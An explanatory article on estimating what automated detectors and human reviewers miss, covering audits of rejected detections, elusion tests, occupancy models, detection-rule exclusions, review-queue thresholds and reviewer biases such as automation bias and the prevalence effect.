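An analyst who knows what influenced the choice of which detections to check can apply the correction to each group separately. Suppose 300 of the rejected detections have low scores and 110 have high scores. The agency checks 20 of the low-scoring ones and finds one real case, then checks 40 of the high-scoring ones and finds 12. If the analyst ignored the scores, 13 real cases in 60 checks would imply about 89 missed events among the 410 rejected detections. Treating the groups separately gives 15 among the low scores and 33 among the high ones, or 48 in total. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy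 measures* describes a similar extension of the method for patients who have had three screening tests.

But the analyst may not know everything that influenced the choice, and de Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from the data whether something is missing. They advise recording anything that might affect who gets checked. The correction also becomes unstable when the filter is good. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which such methods worked poorly when there were few false negatives. With 60 checks of 410 rejections, each real case found adds nearly seven to the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer by chance changes it a lot.

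Checking rejected items less rigorously than accepted ones creates another problem, which de Groot and colleagues call differential verification. Their example is a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and the rest a telephone call 7 to 10 days later, but 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the share of patients with negative results who had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test. An environmental agency would have the same problem if it sent specialists to the accepted sites but only rechecked satellite images of the rejected ones.

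### A random sample of rejected items

If an agency picks rejected detections at random and checks them as carefully as the accepted ones, it meets the correction's assumption by design. It can also calculate how many real cases it might still be missing.

Suppose an agency with WDNR's numbers checks a random sample of 60 of its 410 rejected detections and finds no manure. The other 350 could still include real cases. If 5% of the rejected detections were real, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so 5% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Five percent of 410 is about 20 missed events, so the filter kept at least 64 of 84 real cases, or about three-quarters.

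Because the agency has checked a sizeable part of the rejected pile, an exact calculation lowers the limit slightly, to 18 missed events. The limit rises quickly if the agency finds even one or two real cases.

| Real cases found in 60 checks | Best estimate of missed events | 95% upper limit on missed events | Share of real detections kept, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 78% |
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 69% |
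| 2 | 14 | 39 | 62% |

These 60 checks would increase the specialists' workload of 123 investigations by about half. To show that the filter kept at least 90% of the real detections, the agency would need about 127 checks with no real cases among them, which is more than the original 123 investigations. A cleverer design wouldn't help much, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit needs a number of checks roughly proportional to the size of the rejected pile divided by the number of missed cases it must rule out.

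The agency also has to settle its screening rules before it looks at the audit results. If staff find two real cases and loosen the rules in response, they need a new sample to measure the new rules. The checks also have to be accurate, because a volunteer who mistakes 3% of clean fields for manured ones would wrongly report about two cases in 60 even if the staff had made no mistakes.

Researchers who review scientific literature have audited their own screening this way. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a model excluded most of the irrelevant search results, and the researchers rechecked 207 of its exclusions. They found one mistake, which implies about nine missed papers among the 1,860 exclusions they didn't check (95% interval roughly 0 to 50). They then checked whether nine more papers could change their conclusions. About half of the papers they read in full had qualified, so nine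 more would add about four studies. Four studies wouldn't change any of their rankings, but one finding was based on a majority of 42 out of 83 studies, which would become a minority if all four contradicted it.

The same error rate among rejected items can reduce recall by very different amounts. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found that seven, or 5.7%, belonged in the review. The researchers estimated that about 21 more remained among the papers nobody had reread. Because they had kept 1,522 papers, their screening still had an estimated recall of 98.6%. If 5.7% of WDNR's 410 rejections had been real events, the staff would have missed about 23 and kept only 73% of the real events.

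Even when several filters agree, their rejections still need an audit. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with another language model kept 13 of them, and the researchers reread those 13 and decided that two should have gone on to a full reading.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

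In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a large collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software usually ranks or selects the documents, and people review some or all of its selection. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the unreviewed documents. A sample of 2,399 gives a margin of error of at most two percentage points at 95% confidence, and people in the field became somewhat fixated on that number.

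A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose a search finds 550 of the 1,000 relevant documents in a collection, and the other 450 are among the 90,000 documents left over. The elusion rate is only 0.5%, but the search has missed 45% of the relevant documents. A sample of 2,399 leftover documents would contain about 12 relevant ones. That result is consistent with about 230 to 790 missed documents, and so with recall of about 41% to 70%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

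Some elusion tests don't measure the human filter. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to the company's review software, describes an "Elusion Only" test that samples only documents nobody has coded, so it leaves out everything a person read and rejected. Relativity recommends a different test that samples all documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also advises sampling the documents that reviewers rejected, and warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. According to the law firm Sidley, the elusion test in a patent case about neck-worn fans did cover documents that the party had reviewed and judged not responsive.

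*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analyses a case in which a human filter discarded many relevant documents. A law firm had contract lawyers review 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert separately judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. A machine-learning tool selected 97% of the documents the expert considered relevant, but only 64% remained after the contract lawyers removed those they considered irrelevant. With a generative AI tool, the same filter reduced recall from 88% to about 60%.

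The filter raised the precision of the machine-learning tool's selection from roughly 9% to 39%, a likelihood ratio of about 6. The reviewer in the first section's 1,000-detection example had the same ratio but lost only a tenth of the real cases, while these lawyers lost a third. A filter's effect on precision is therefore a poor guide to how many real cases it discards.

Some of this loss is a matter of opinion. Of the documents that the lawyers accepted, the expert considered 61% irrelevant, and Cormack and Grossman argue that neither side's judgement is infallible. They cite an earlier study in which one expert judged the same documents twice. Of the documents the expert marked relevant at least once, only 60% to 81% were marked relevant both times. For manure detections, a field visit usually gives a clearer answer than this kind of document review.

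### Estimating errors in wildlife recordings

Ecologists often want to know where a species lives rather than which recordings contain it, and for that they can estimate the errors in a set of detections without correcting each one. In *A new framework for analysing automated acoustic species detection data*, Chambert, Waddle and colleagues (2018) developed a way to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. A person checks a small part of the software's detections (post-validation), and a statistical model uses the results to allow for false positives in the rest. In their simulations, the occupancy estimates were very accurate with as little as 1% of the data checked. They also applied the method to two sets of frog recordings.

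Occupancy models use repeated recordings to account for missed animals. If software detects a frog on 60% of the nights at sites where it lives, and the nights are independent, it will miss the frog on five nights in a row only about 1% of the time. The model uses the pattern of hits and misses across nights to estimate the nightly detection rate, and then the number of occupied sites with no detections.

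WDNR couldn't have relied on the same method, because a spreading event doesn't recur every night and fresh snow can hide it. The 1% figure is also a poor guide to how many rejections to audit, since 1% of WDNR's 410 is only four fields.

Later simulations in *Dynamic wildlife occupancy models using automated acoustic monitoring data* support the general approach. Small amounts of manual checking gave nearly unbiased estimates even with a poor detector, but some ways of grouping the detections made the estimates unreliable.

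*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) presents ACORN, a method that keeps all unreviewed items in the analysis. ACORN estimates how much more likely each confidence score is for a real detection than for a false one, and uses that as evidence about whether the species is present. A recording with a low score counts as weak evidence. When an expert reviews a recording, the expert's label replaces the score. On bird recordings and camera-trap images, ACORN's conclusions came close to those from fully labelled data, with far fewer reviews than untargeted checking needed. But ACORN deliberately picks unrepresentative items for review, so an analyst can't simply apply the share of real cases among them to the unreviewed items.

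### When a lost case matters more than a false alarm

How strict a filter should be depends on the value of finding a real case compared with the cost of following up a detection. If every follow-up costs the same whatever it finds, a follow-up is worthwhile when the chance that the detection is real, multiplied by the value of a real case, exceeds that cost. WDNR's staff used a threshold of an even chance of manure, which is right if finding a real event is worth the cost of two follow-ups. If it is worth the cost of ten, staff should forward anything with more than a 10% chance of being real, even though most of the borderline detections will be false.

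Some lost cases matter less because another case provides the same information. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) used a model and two sets of documents to study what a legal search misses. Even at moderate recall, the missed documents were unlikely to contain topics absent from those already found. That is reassuring for a lawyer who wants to know the facts of a case, though a single missed document could still matter. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a patient whose cancer a reviewer dismissed, because finding other people's cancers doesn't help that patient.

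Losing a real case also matters less if there will be another chance to catch it. If an analyst rejects a real methane plume, the satellite may detect the leak again on its next pass. But the second detection helps only if the analyst doesn't reject it for the same reason, for instance because no pipeline appears on the map.

### Rejections that become standing rules

A reviewer who wrongly rejects a detection loses one case, but a rule based on that decision can reject every similar case. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) used a rule to remove bird species that don't plausibly live in the wild near each recorder. At a zoo in Abu Dhabi, it removed 517 detections, including 466 of tawny owls, some with scores as high as 0.999. The researchers think these were either captive birds or other sounds the software misidentified. Removing both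 makes sense in a study of wild birds, but the same rule would be a serious mistake in a search for escaped ones.

Computer security teams routinely create such rules. They use detection rules to search activity logs for signs of an attack, and when a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion for the harmless activity that triggers it. One detection rule looks for programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords can be stolen. In November 2021, a maintainer added another Windows program to the rule's list of exceptions after it had caused false alarms. With that one-line change, the rule no longer raises an alert when that program reads the memory.

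*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces such changes through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Most removals came in the first year, and hardly any came after about two years.

A likely reason is that maintainers usually review a rule when it raises an alert. An exclusion prevents the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. Maintainers also don't seem to prioritize the exclusions that could do the most harm. Exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection to cover an attack technique lasted about as long as exclusions on rules with backup, although the first group had only 71 exclusions.

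Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted exclusions, so their results don't show how many attacks got through. Their automatic method for identifying exclusions also makes mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, about 83% of the changes it flagged were real exclusions. But some exclusions are easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could imitate 64% of the file names and locations that maintainers had excluded, just by choosing a suitable file name. The researchers suggest starting a review with the 12% that are both easy to imitate and broad.

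An organisation could log the alerts that its exclusions suppress and check a random sample, but attacks may be too rare for this to work well. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security centre where 0.01% of alerts were true attacks. By the rule of three, an organisation would have to check about 30,000 suppressed alerts and find no attacks to show that the rate among them was below 0.01%.

Testing the filter on known real cases takes much less work. If a reviewer or a set of rules passes all of 60 randomly chosen real cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that the filter passes at least 95% of cases like them, however rare such cases are. But known cases that resemble the ones the filter misses are hard to find. Attackers can read SigmaHQ's exclusions too, and choose methods that the rules ignore.

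## Which detections to send to a reviewer

Reviewers often have time to check only some of a model's detections. WDNR's staff checked all 533 of theirs, but analysts at the UN's methane alert programme had more than 31,000 in 11 months. An organisation with that many detections needs a rule for choosing which to review. Most rules send reviewers the detections with intermediate confidence scores.

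### Two thresholds

Muric and Minton study a policy with two thresholds. The system accepts every detection above the upper threshold and rejects every detection below the lower one, and a person checks the rest.

Suppose a detection has a probability p of being real. Without a review, the system should accept it if p is above 0.5 and reject it otherwise. It will then be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes that risk, so the value of a review is

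min(p, 1 − p)

The chance that the model's label is wrong is 0.5 for a detection at p = 0.5, but only 0.05 at p = 0.95. To make as few mistakes as possible, a team should start with the detections closest to 0.5 and work outward until it runs out of time.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items, half with scores clustered near 0 and half with scores clustered near 1. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect system. When reviewers checked the best-chosen 20% of items, F1 reached about 0.93. Under the same assumptions, F1 would be about 0.88 with no review and 0.91 if reviewers checked 20% at random. Further reviews helped progressively less because the remaining items had scores closer to 0 or 1.

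The policy assumes that scores are calibrated, and it can send reviewers the wrong detections if they aren't. In Wisconsin, fewer than 10% of detections with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 were real, compared with about 35% of those above 0.8. An agency that treated those scores as probabilities would have sent its reviewers the detections near 0.5, where a review was worth less than 0.1. It would have accepted those above 0.8 without review, although reviewing them was worth about 0.35.

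Muric and Minton also applied the policy to their own software for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. But they had no correct answers for those pairs and used the software's scores instead, so the result depends on calibrated scores and perfect reviewers.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The same calculation works for an imperfect reviewer, a case that Muric and Minton leave to future work. If the reviewer passes a share a of real detections and a share b of false ones, and the verdict is final, the value of a review falls to

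min(p, 1 − p) − p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

The two subtracted terms are the chance that the reviewer rejects a real detection and the chance that the reviewer passes a false one. If a reviewer passes 90% of real detections and 15% of false ones, a review at p = 0.5 cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 12.5%. At p = 0.95, a review raises it from 5% to about 10%, because the reviewer wrongly rejects more real detections than there were false ones to remove.

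A review increases accuracy only if the odds that the detection is real lie between b/a and (1 − b)/(1 − a), which for this reviewer is a probability between about 14% and 89%. Below 14%, a detection is probably false even if the reviewer passes it, and above 89% it is probably real even if the reviewer rejects it. With pass rates of 44% and 26%, as in the small Wisconsin overlap, the range narrows to about 37% to 57%.

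These limits assume that the reviewer is equally accurate at every score. If the detections near 0.5 are also the hardest for people to judge, the reviewer may do little better than chance on them, and reviewing them may add almost nothing.

### How the goal changes the queue

Checking the detections nearest 0.5 minimises the total number of mistakes, but many organisations care more about one kind of mistake than the other. Suppose a system has accepted 300 detections, 100 at each of p = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Of these, 180 are real, so precision is 60%. A reviewer who makes no mistakes has time to check 100 of them.

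| Policy | Real detections kept | False detections kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Check the 0.9 group | 180 | 110 | 62% |
| Check the 0.6 group | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Check the 0.3 group | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| Drop the 0.3 group, check nothing | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Drop the 0.3 group, check the 0.6 group | 150 | 10 | 94% |

If the organisation wants to keep every real case, the reviewer should check the 0.3 group, which contains the most false detections. Dropping that group without review gives almost the same precision but loses 30 real cases. The last policy in the table makes the fewest mistakes, keeping 10 false detections and losing 30 real ones. It also matches the two-threshold policy, since the 0.6 group is the closest of the three to 0.5.

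Checking the 0.3 group is less attractive when the reviewer is imperfect. If the reviewer passes 90% of real detections and 15% of false ones, precision is 74.5%, slightly lower than if the organisation had dropped the group. The benefit of the review is then the 27 real cases it saves, which doesn't justify the review for an organisation that cares only about precision.

The organisation can give the two kinds of error different weights. If losing a real case is w times as bad as keeping a false one, the value of a perfect review becomes the smaller of w × p and 1 − p. Checking is then most useful at p = 1/(1 + w), which is 0.2 when w is 4. In the example, the 0.3 group becomes the best one to check once w is above 1.33.

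Muric and Minton note that maximising F1 also moves the review band, so that the most useful reviews are no longer centred on a score of 0.5. For calibrated scores, the best single threshold is half the highest F1 the system can reach, so a system that can reach an F1 of 0.8 should accept anything scoring above 0.4. Their main formula has a different goal, because it counts only the real cases accepted. Taken literally, it would have the system accept everything without review, since it does not penalise false positives.

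For some goals, it makes sense to check the highest-scoring detections first. An ecologist who wants to know whether a bird species lives at a site needs only one real recording of it. The quickest way to find one is to check the detections of that species from the highest score down and stop at the first real one.

### Low confidence and fixable errors

Sending low-confidence detections to a reviewer works only if low scores mark errors that a person can correct. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes a process that could test this. To produce reference answers, such as dosages and entry criteria, for 23 clinical trial protocols, one person and two language models each extracted the information. A third model, GPT-5, then chose one of the three answers or wrote its own, and gave each decision a confidence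 score.

Two experts divided up the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and upheld 35 of them. Both experts also reviewed 24 decisions drawn at random from the rest and upheld them all. Low confidence therefore seems to have marked somewhat riskier items, but seven out of eight reviews of those items changed nothing. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because all five overturned decisions would fall in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time if confidence had nothing to do with errors.

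Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that the model is robust even where its confidence is lower. But many low scores may have gone to questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the experts would have had no reason to overrule the model.

A study of brain images suggests that people also struggle with the items a model finds hard. *CellBoost* (Qian, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds fluorescently marked neurons in slices of mouse brain. The software averages the scores of 30 detectors and uses two thresholds to sort candidates into "positive", "unsure" and "negative". People label the unsure candidates, and the researchers report that human disagreement was concentrated in this group. In one test on three brains, two annotators disagreed on 12%, 23% and 32% of the unsure candidates.

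When two people disagree about whether something is a marked neuron, one of them is wrong. In the brain with 32% disagreement, the annotators' average error rate must therefore have been at least 16%. The disagreements also went mostly one way. In two sets of checks, the same annotator said yes and the other said no in 83 of 86 disagreements and 91 of 97. The laboratory's count of neurons in the unsure group would therefore have depended on which annotator did the reviewing. Agreeing on a standard would probably have helped more than adding reviews.

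A low score can also mean that there is little information about a case. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested systems that suggest a rare disease from a list of a patient's symptoms. Their own search tool flagged the tenth of its answers in which it was most confident. These included none of the answers for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but about a quarter of those for patients with more than 15. The tool's first suggestion was still right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, slightly below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven. A reviewer who sees only the same one or two findings may not improve on the tool, but a doctor who can examine the patient might.

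### Confident errors

A reviewer who receives only low-confidence detections never sees high-confidence false positives. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors such a policy would miss. Their software classifies reviews of scientific papers as written by a person, written by a person and polished by AI, or written entirely by AI. If predictions with a confidence below 0.80 go to a person, the software still handles 79% of reviews automatically, and 94.7% of those classifications are correct.

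The other 5.3% are confident errors, and they make up about 4% of all the reviews. The software's error rates for the three types imply that it misclassifies about 12% of reviews overall, so roughly a third of its errors would never reach a reviewer. Duarte and colleagues found its confidence scores well calibrated, which makes the number of confident errors predictable but doesn't prevent them.

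Better scores can't always fix this, because they don't correct wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues note that if a system is right on a share p of cases and accepts a share c of its answers, the accuracy of the accepted answers can't exceed p/c. The best of eight small language models they tested named the right disease for only 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare conditions. If a hospital accepted a tenth of that model's answers, at most 46% of them could be right, even if the scores ranked the answers perfectly. The researchers' search tool did much better, but about 30% of its answers in the top tenth by confidence were still wrong.

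The choice of confidence measure also matters. For Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes that might explain a patient's symptoms, the score of the top suggestion did not help identify reliable answers. The gap between the top two scores worked better. In the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, the top suggestion was right 29.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% overall. Jiang and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the scores alone which measure will work better, so choosing between them requires cases with known answers.

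An organisation can estimate the rate of confident errors by checking a random sample of the detections that it accepts automatically. Qian and colleagues had people check 250 candidates from each of three brains that the software had confidently labelled "positive", and found error rates of 4.4%, 12.8% and 23.2%. The same software was about five times as likely to be wrong in one brain as in another. Checking 500 candidates, half of them from the unsure group, took less than two hours on average, whereas the researchers estimate that marking 10,000 neurons by hand would take 50 hours.

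An audit like this does not change the rest of the list, so the organisation has to act on the result, for instance by raising the upper threshold. Qian and colleagues added the checked candidates to the training data, which noticeably improved the software's performance on one of the brains.

Sampling works especially well when many errors have the same cause. At the Abu Dhabi zoo, false detections of tawny owls, some with scores close to 1, made up more than a quarter of all bird detections. A random sample of 20 detections would have included about six of them, enough to make anyone who knows the region's birds suspicious.

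### Thresholds from checked recordings

Researchers who study bird sounds use checked samples to set a separate confidence threshold for each species. Many use BirdNET, free software that recognises more than 6,000 species. It divides a recording into three-second segments and gives each species a confidence score in each segment. Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, note that BirdNET may identify some species correctly at a score of 0.25 but is rarely right about others below 0.99. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* also found that the best threshold varied widely between species, and that it varied with the purpose of the study.

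In *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024), Wood and Kahl recommend either reviewing detections down to a chosen score or converting the scores to probabilities. To convert them, a researcher does the following for each species:

1. Pick detections with a range of scores, from low to high.
2. Have an expert listen to each one and mark it right or wrong.
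3. Fit a logistic curve, which gives the probability that a detection is right at each score.
4. Find the score at which that probability reaches a target, such as 0.90.

*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* sets out the curve as an equation, where c is the confidence score:

ln(odds that the detection is right) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(c / (1 − c))

The researcher estimates β₀ and β₁ from the checked recordings. Suppose β₁ is 0.8 for two species, but β₀ is 2 for a bird with a distinctive call and −1 for one that sounds like other birds nearby. A detection with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1. Detections of the first bird reach those odds at a score of about 0.56, and detections of the second at about 0.98. With a single threshold of 0.8, the researcher would discard many good detections of the first bird and accept many doubtful ones of the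 second.

A target of 0.90 can mean that every accepted detection has at least a 90% chance of being right, or that 90% of all accepted detections are right. The second standard is more lenient because detections with high scores make up for doubtful ones. In the example with three groups, a 75% target applied to each detection would keep only the 0.9 group, with 90 real cases. If the target applied to all accepted detections together, it would also keep the 0.6 group, for a total of 150 real cases. Software from the BirdNET Team offers both options, and researchers should report which one they used.

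Rare species are a problem because there may be few recordings to check. The biodiversity index study sets a minimum of eight checked recordings per species, including at least one right and one wrong. If seven of only eight are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%. *A post-processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* (2024) instead uses mixed models, which analyse the species together, so estimates for species with few recordings also draw on data from the others. Its estimates of bird communities were similar to those from observers counting birds in the field.

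The choice of threshold can change a study's results substantially. The biodiversity index study had no expert-checked recordings yet, so it used a threshold of 0.5 for every species. At its site in Zimbabwe, the software reported 62 species at a threshold of 0.10 but only 10 at 0.90.

A threshold fitted at one site may also fail at another, because calibration depends on the base rate. If the bird calls a tenth as often in a second forest and similar sounds are just as frequent, a score that meant a 90% chance of a correct detection in the first forest means less than a 50% chance in the second. Researchers who move their recorders therefore need to check a new sample.

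### Learned deferral

Confidence scores measure only how likely the model is to be right. In learned deferral, a system also predicts how likely the reviewer is to be right about each item, and sends the reviewer those on which a person should do better. Suppose a manure detector faces three kinds of detection:

| Detection | Chance that the model is right | Chance that the reviewer is right | Gain from review |
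|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patch with a straight edge, like a hedge | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Faint patch under thin cloud | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Bold patch that resembles a solar installation | 85% | 98% | 13 points |

A two-threshold policy that reviews everything between 0.3 and 0.7 would send the reviewer the hedge-like patches and the faint ones, although people do slightly worse than the model on the faint ones. It would never send the bold patches. Learned deferral would send the hedge-like and bold patches, so it can catch confident errors of a kind that people recognise.

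Muric and Minton trace the idea to earlier work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a classifier together with a rule for deferring to an expert. Verma and Nalisnick later extended the approach to several experts, so that the system also chooses which one to consult. That could matter a great deal in tasks like face matching, where some reviewers are far more accurate than others. But Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that even for simple linear models, finding the best combination of classifier and deferral rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

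Data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. To learn when a reviewer does better than the model, the system needs examples that include the model's prediction, the reviewer's verdict and the correct answer. Most organisations have no such examples for detections that the reviewer rejected. The system's predictions about reviewers are also specific to particular people, and may become inaccurate when staff leave or gain experience.

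Muric and Minton suggest comparing a learned system with the best pair of thresholds for the same number of reviews. If the system does no better, the thresholds are preferable because they are easier to explain and maintain. An organisation without enough data to train a system can try a simpler version by hand. WDNR could sort its detections into types, such as hedges, stubble and faint patches, and send specialists to a random sample of each, including some that the office had rejected. If the office did no better than the model on faint patches, its staff could stop reviewing them.

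## How reviewers judge when a model has gone first

A reviewer's pass rates depend on what the model shows, how common real cases are in the queue and how many false alarms the reviewer has already seen. The table starts with the reviewer from the first section, who passes 90% of real detections and 15% of false ones, then shows four changes to that behaviour. The model has again produced 1,000 detections, of which 200 are real.

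| Reviewer's behaviour | Real detections passed | False detections passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every detection as usual | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Accepts a third of detections without judging them | 187 | 347 | 35% |
| Demands more evidence | 150 | 40 | 79% |
| Demands less evidence | 192 | 240 | 44% |
| Rejects a third of detections without judging them | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The reviewers who demand more or less evidence than usual can still tell real detections from false ones as well as before, and only their threshold for passing a detection has changed. The reviewer in the last row rejects a third of the real cases that the usual reviewer passes, but an agency that tracked only precision wouldn't notice.

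### Accepting the model's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system and discount evidence against it. A reviewer who accepts wrong flags lowers precision, as in the table's second row. If the model also gives low risk scores to real cases, a reviewer who trusts those scores lowers recall.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much-cited 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were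 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the comparison is between wrong and correct suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and none, part of each drop may be the loss of useful help.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with a better comparison, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

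Wrong AI advice can cause both kinds of error, as Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI risk estimate that was either correct or deliberately wrong. In benign cases, early-stage residents chose the right next step 76% of the time when the estimate was correct and 48% when it was too high. In malignant cases, they did so 92% of the time when the estimate was correct and 48% when it was too low. Across all cases, advanced residents did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3% right) as with correct ones (90.7%).

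Experience helped in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. The aneurysm study probably had only three very experienced readers, and the residents read text rather than images, so neither result shows that experts are immune. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weak or no evidence of the bias.

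The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If rejecting a detection requires a written explanation and passing it takes one click, reviewers will probably pass more false ones.

### Rare cases and rich queues

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

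The low-prevalence effect doesn't seem to come from searching alone, so it may also affect reviewers, who don't have to search because the model has already drawn a box. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva that split the task in two. People first picked the item that looked most like the target, then decided whether it was a target. The prevalence effect returned in the second decision, which is much like a reviewer's job.

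*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before saying one was present, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

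The prevalence effect therefore resembles the table's third row, with lower recall and higher precision. On the first section's fire camera, the usual reviewer has a precision of about 19% and keeps about 86 of the 96 detected fires. A reviewer as strict as the third row's would have a precision of about 37% but keep only 72 fires.

A stricter standard can be right, because even a fixed rule like WDNR's "more likely than not" requires stronger evidence when real cases are rarer. It does more harm where missing a real case has serious consequences, as with fires and tumours.

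A model that sorts the material first makes real cases more common in the queue, so it should make reviewers more willing to judge a case real. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested this with 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists, who didn't know the proportion, shared the readings and discussed any mammogram that one of them had flagged. They caught 81% of the cancers and would have recalled 33% of the healthy women. The original radiologists had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and had caught 61% and recalled 1.6%.

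The likelihood ratio fell from about 39 to 2.5, and a lower threshold for recall can't explain the whole drop. If the evidence is normally distributed, radiologists as good as the original ones would have caught about 98% of the cancers while recalling a third of the healthy women. The study's radiologists probably did worse partly because they had no earlier images, biopsy history or reported symptoms. The experiment therefore supports a shift toward leniency but doesn't isolate its size.

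The same radiologists read the mammograms again at least six weeks later, this time with an AI system's scores and marks. The system's threshold suited ordinary screening, and on its own it flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women. The radiologists moved toward those rates, catching 75% of the cancers and recalling 14% of the healthy women. They switched from positive to negative on 168 readings and from negative to positive on six. A third of the readings they switched to negative were of cancers. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings may explain some of the switches, but not why nearly all were from positive to negative.

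In that experiment, the AI's advice raised precision from 71% to 84% and lowered recall. A queue with a higher share of true detections probably had the opposite effect. If an agency raises its model's threshold to improve precision, its reviewers may therefore become more lenient and undo some of the gain.

### Long queues and repeated false alarms

People who see many false alarms may stop examining each alarm properly, which is called alarm fatigue. If they reject detections out of habit, recall falls and precision may stay the same, as in the table's last row.

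School gun detection shows how few of the flags in a review queue may need action. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from school cameras for guns, and its own staff check the software's flags before a school district receives an alert. A Maryland state inspector general found that in Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the flags, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*, Newsweek). At those rates, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call. Not all the other alerts were false, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. But a district employee who cancelled every alert without opening it would have been right not to call the police more than 99% of the time.

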